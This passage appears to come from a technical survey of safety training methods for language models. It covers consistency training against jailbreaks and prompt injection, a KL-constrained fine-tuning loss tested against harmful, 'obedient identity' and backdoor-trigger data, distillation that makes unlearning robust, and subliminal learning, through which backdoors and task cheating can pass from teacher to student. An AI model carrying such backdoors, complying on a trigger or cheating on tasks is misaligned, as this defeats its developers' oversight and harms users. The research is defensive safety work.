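- *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) combines attacks on the prompt with distribution matching. Adversarial training of language models usually teaches one prescribed refusal for each attacked prompt. Here a copy of the model supplies the target instead, much as a teacher does in robust distillation.
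- In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), the teacher sees the direct harmful request, which it refuses by default, and the student sees the same request rewritten as a jailbreak.
- *RAISED* (2026) deals with prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. A frozen model reads the clean material and supplies the next-token distributions, and the student has to match them on both clean and tampered versions. Including the clean versions limits how far the student drifts from its original behaviour.
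- *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tries targets in other parts of the network.

Consistency training can also teach a model to ignore too much. A wrapper may contain a false hint, but it may also contain a correction or a useful fact. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) re-tested both methods and concluded that the models learned to follow cues less often, but not to judge which ones to follow. Output matching also reduced one Gemma model's accuracy on plain questions from 59.6% to 51.2%, a loss that Irpan and colleagues had not seen.

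If the model answers the plain prompt badly, that answer is a poor training target. Irpan and colleagues avoided this in the jailbreak experiments by keeping only requests that the model refused when asked plainly, and they warn that the method could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) investigates this danger for output and activation matching. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites evidence that such training can worsen a model's existing misalignment.

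### Keeping a fine-tuned model close to a safe one

Companies let customers fine-tune models on their own data, which can undo safety training even when the data are harmless. One remedy is to penalise the fine-tuned model for moving away from the safe original. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that the effect of this penalty depends heavily on where in the answer it is applied.

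They first measured the KL divergence between safety-trained models and their base versions at each position of a harmful answer. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Safety training had mostly taught the models to begin with a refusal, as in the "Sorry" and "Sure" example.

Two experiments support this. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but when the researchers supplied the first words of a refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer to the safety-trained version, it continued with harmful content 42.1% of the time.

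Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples also changed the early tokens most, and six training steps raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. Qi and colleagues therefore proposed a fine-tuning loss that resists change most strongly at the start of the answer:

$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \ln\frac{p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_{\text{safe}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

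Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the constraint at position $t$. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. They derive the loss from a reinforcement learning objective that has a KL penalty at every position, although the loss as written is not a KL penalty.

The gradient shows how it works. At each position it equals the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

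$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \ln\frac{p_{\text{safe}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

At the start of fine-tuning the two models are identical, so $w_t$ is 1. If training then raises a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.1, $w_t$ falls to 0.02 with $\beta_t=2$, and further training hardly raises the probability. With $\beta_t=0.1$, $w_t$ falls only to 0.89, and training continues almost as usual.

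The table gives the rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT. Before fine-tuning, no rate was above 1.8%. The "obedient identity" data teach the model to see itself as an agent that always complies, and the backdoor data teach it to comply when a trigger appears.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama, standard | Llama, constrained | Gemma, standard | Gemma, constrained |
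|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Obedient identity | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Backdoor, trigger present | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

The constraint removed most of the harm from the attacks, and the models still learned the useful tasks. The largest loss was in school mathematics, where Llama reached 37.4% accuracy with the constraint and 41.7% without it, though Gemma's accuracy did not fall.

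These results apply when a company runs the fine-tuning and chooses the loss. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune without the constraint. The three attacks also came from earlier work, so the results don't cover data designed to exploit the constraint's weakness after the fifth token.

Qi and colleagues also tried to extend the effect of safety training further into the answer. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They also trained it on its original answers to harmless requests, which is again a form of matching. With five harmful tokens supplied, the rate of harmful answers fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with 40 tokens from 57.0% to 4.5%. Against an attack that optimises a string of text added to the prompt, the rate fell only from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same benchmark.

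This is the closest the paper's main experiments come to adversarial training, although the harmful openings came from a prepared set rather than from a search for the worst one. That may be why the model did much better against supplied openings than against the optimised text. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar deepening from staged preference training. Between positions 20 and 100, its models suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as models with standard preference training.

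### Distilling a model after unlearning

A model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. Unlearning methods try to remove the capability itself, such as knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, but a little fine-tuning often brings it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked whether fine-tuning would still restore the capability if unlearning worked perfectly, as judged by the model's outputs.

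Researchers trained a small language model (100 million parameters) on equal amounts of English and Korean. They also trained an "oracle" of the same design on English alone, so it never learned Korean. They then trained two students to match the oracle's outputs, using a KL loss on text in both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. The loss approached zero for both, so both students predicted text almost exactly as the oracle did.

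Next they fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps, trying ten learning rates and recording the best result for the attacker at each point. The student that started from the bilingual weights relearned Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights relearned it about as slowly as the oracle. The same thing happened in a second experiment, in which the models were meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

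A network with two weights shows how equal outputs can hide this difference. Its output is $a\,b\,x$, where $b$ detects something useful in the input $x$ and $a$ controls whether the network uses it. When $a=0$, the output is always zero, whether $b$ is 1 or 0.01. Training changes $a$ at a rate proportional to $b$, and the effect of that change on the output is also proportional to $b$. The first training step therefore moves the output 10,000 times as far when $b$ is 1 as when it is 0.01. Output matching can't remove the detector, because the detector doesn't affect the output until $a$ changes.

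In practice there is no oracle to copy, so Lee and colleagues used three existing unlearning methods to make the teacher. One of them, MaxEnt, is also a kind of matching, because it pulls predictions on unwanted text towards a uniform distribution, as label smoothing does for every image. It trains normally on the rest. In the arithmetic experiment, MaxEnt cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 86.8% to 1.3%, and accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to 79.5%. Fine-tuning quickly restored the lost skills. Lee and colleagues also distilled the unlearned models into students with random weights, which relearned the skills much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the unwanted data.

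Training from random weights takes about as much computation as training the original model. A compromise, called UNDO, damages the unlearned weights $\theta$ only partly before distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialise a network, and $\beta$ scales it. A larger $\alpha$ makes relearning slower but requires longer distillation. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much computation. UNDO also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

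The evidence on a realistic model is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B to remove knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons. UNDO slowed relearning in all their set-ups, but MMLU accuracy fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. They attribute the weaker result to too little distillation, which used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original training corpus. That is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that more distillation would help.

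The constraint that Qi and colleagues propose holds a model's outputs close to those of a safe reference model. This keeps the model refusing, but the reference model's weights still contain the dangerous knowledge.

### Subliminal learning

A student that starts from random weights can match a teacher's outputs without acquiring abilities that the outputs hide. With shared starting weights, the opposite can happen, and the student picks up traits that have no visible connection to the outputs it copies. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

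1. Instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of random numbers.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. Fine-tune a student on the rest, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often says "cat". Cloud and colleagues found this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and, for a few animals, with the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

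Their theorem explains why this can happen when the teacher and student start from the same weights $\theta_0$. Suppose the teacher has moved a small distance $\delta$, and let $J$ be the matrix of rates at which the outputs on some input change with the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. One gradient step of size $\eta$ on half the squared difference moves the student by

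$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,J^\top J\,\delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta\theta = \eta\,\|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher, whatever the input. If the teacher acquired its trait by a small gradient step that lowered some loss, then to a first approximation the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a model has two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, both starting at zero. Its output on number tasks is $w_1+w_2$, and its preference for cats is $w_1$. Raising the teacher's $w_1$ to 0.1 makes its number output 0.1. The student is trained only on that output, and one update with learning rate $\eta=0.5$ raises both its weights to 0.05. Its number output now matches the teacher's exactly, and its preference for cats is half the teacher's. In a differently initialised model, the preference for cats might be $-w_1$,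 and the same update would reduce it.

Researchers have studied the effect in a digit classifier with extra outputs that have nothing to do with digits. The teacher learns to classify digits, and the student learns to copy only the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student still classifies real digits much better than chance. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, trace this to the layers that both kinds of output share. In their experiments, the effect occurred only when the teacher and student started from the same weights, and it was stronger with more extra outputs.

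The theorem covers one small training step, but real training takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that later steps are not guaranteed to stay aligned once the teacher has moved far from the starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) tests longer training on the digit task and attributes the transfer there to alignment that persists beyond the first step.

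Shared starting weights are sufficient in the theorem but not necessary in language models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned many pairs of small Pythia models, most with 160 million parameters. The table shows how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did, and by how much those students exceeded their own controls.

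| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect was statistically significant in every row but much weaker between different models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found weaker transfer between models.

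Shared weights matter even less when the student matches the teacher's full distribution. Tang and colleagues had students write ordinary text, removed anything related to the animal, and trained the students to match the teacher's probabilities for every next token. Transfer occurred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and pairs that shared a base model showed no consistent advantage. One reason is that the teacher's distribution gives the word "bear" a probability at every position, even in text that never mentions bears, and the student learns it. Filtering the text is therefore not enough if the student is also trained on the probabilities. When the students matched only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, leaving out 43 tokens that spell the names of ten animals cut the transfer sharply, though some remained between copies of the same model.

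The effect also depends on how the student trains. Nief and colleagues called it an artifact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that restricts each weight update to a small number of directions, called the rank. They found transfer only at intermediate ranks, and none when they fine-tuned all the weights. The transfer also largely disappeared when the instructions at the start of the prompt differed between training and testing.

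In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) contradict the claim about LoRA. Once they tuned the learning rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly. With 25,800 number sequences, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

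In their experiments, penalising the size of the weight update increased the transfer of hidden preferences. In a related experiment, students trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers selected to carry a hidden preference for owls. Strengthening the KL constraint towards the original model also increased transfer, and there was almost no transfer when the constraint was weak. Feng and colleagues suggest that a constraint favours small changes to the model, and that learning a simple preference is an easy way to fit the data with a small change. A KL penalty may therefore protect refusals, as in the experiments of Qi and colleagues, while also making an unwanted preference more likely to transfer.

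Most of this work concerns harmless preferences. *Beyond Owls* (2026) shows that more serious traits can also transfer, including a backdoor and a tendency to cheat on tasks, although the effect depends on the exact set-up. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), students picked up misaligned behaviour from a misaligned teacher even when a different model had written the harmless training text. Harmless training text therefore doesn't show that a student is aligned, so a developer who distils from a flawed teacher has to test the student directly.
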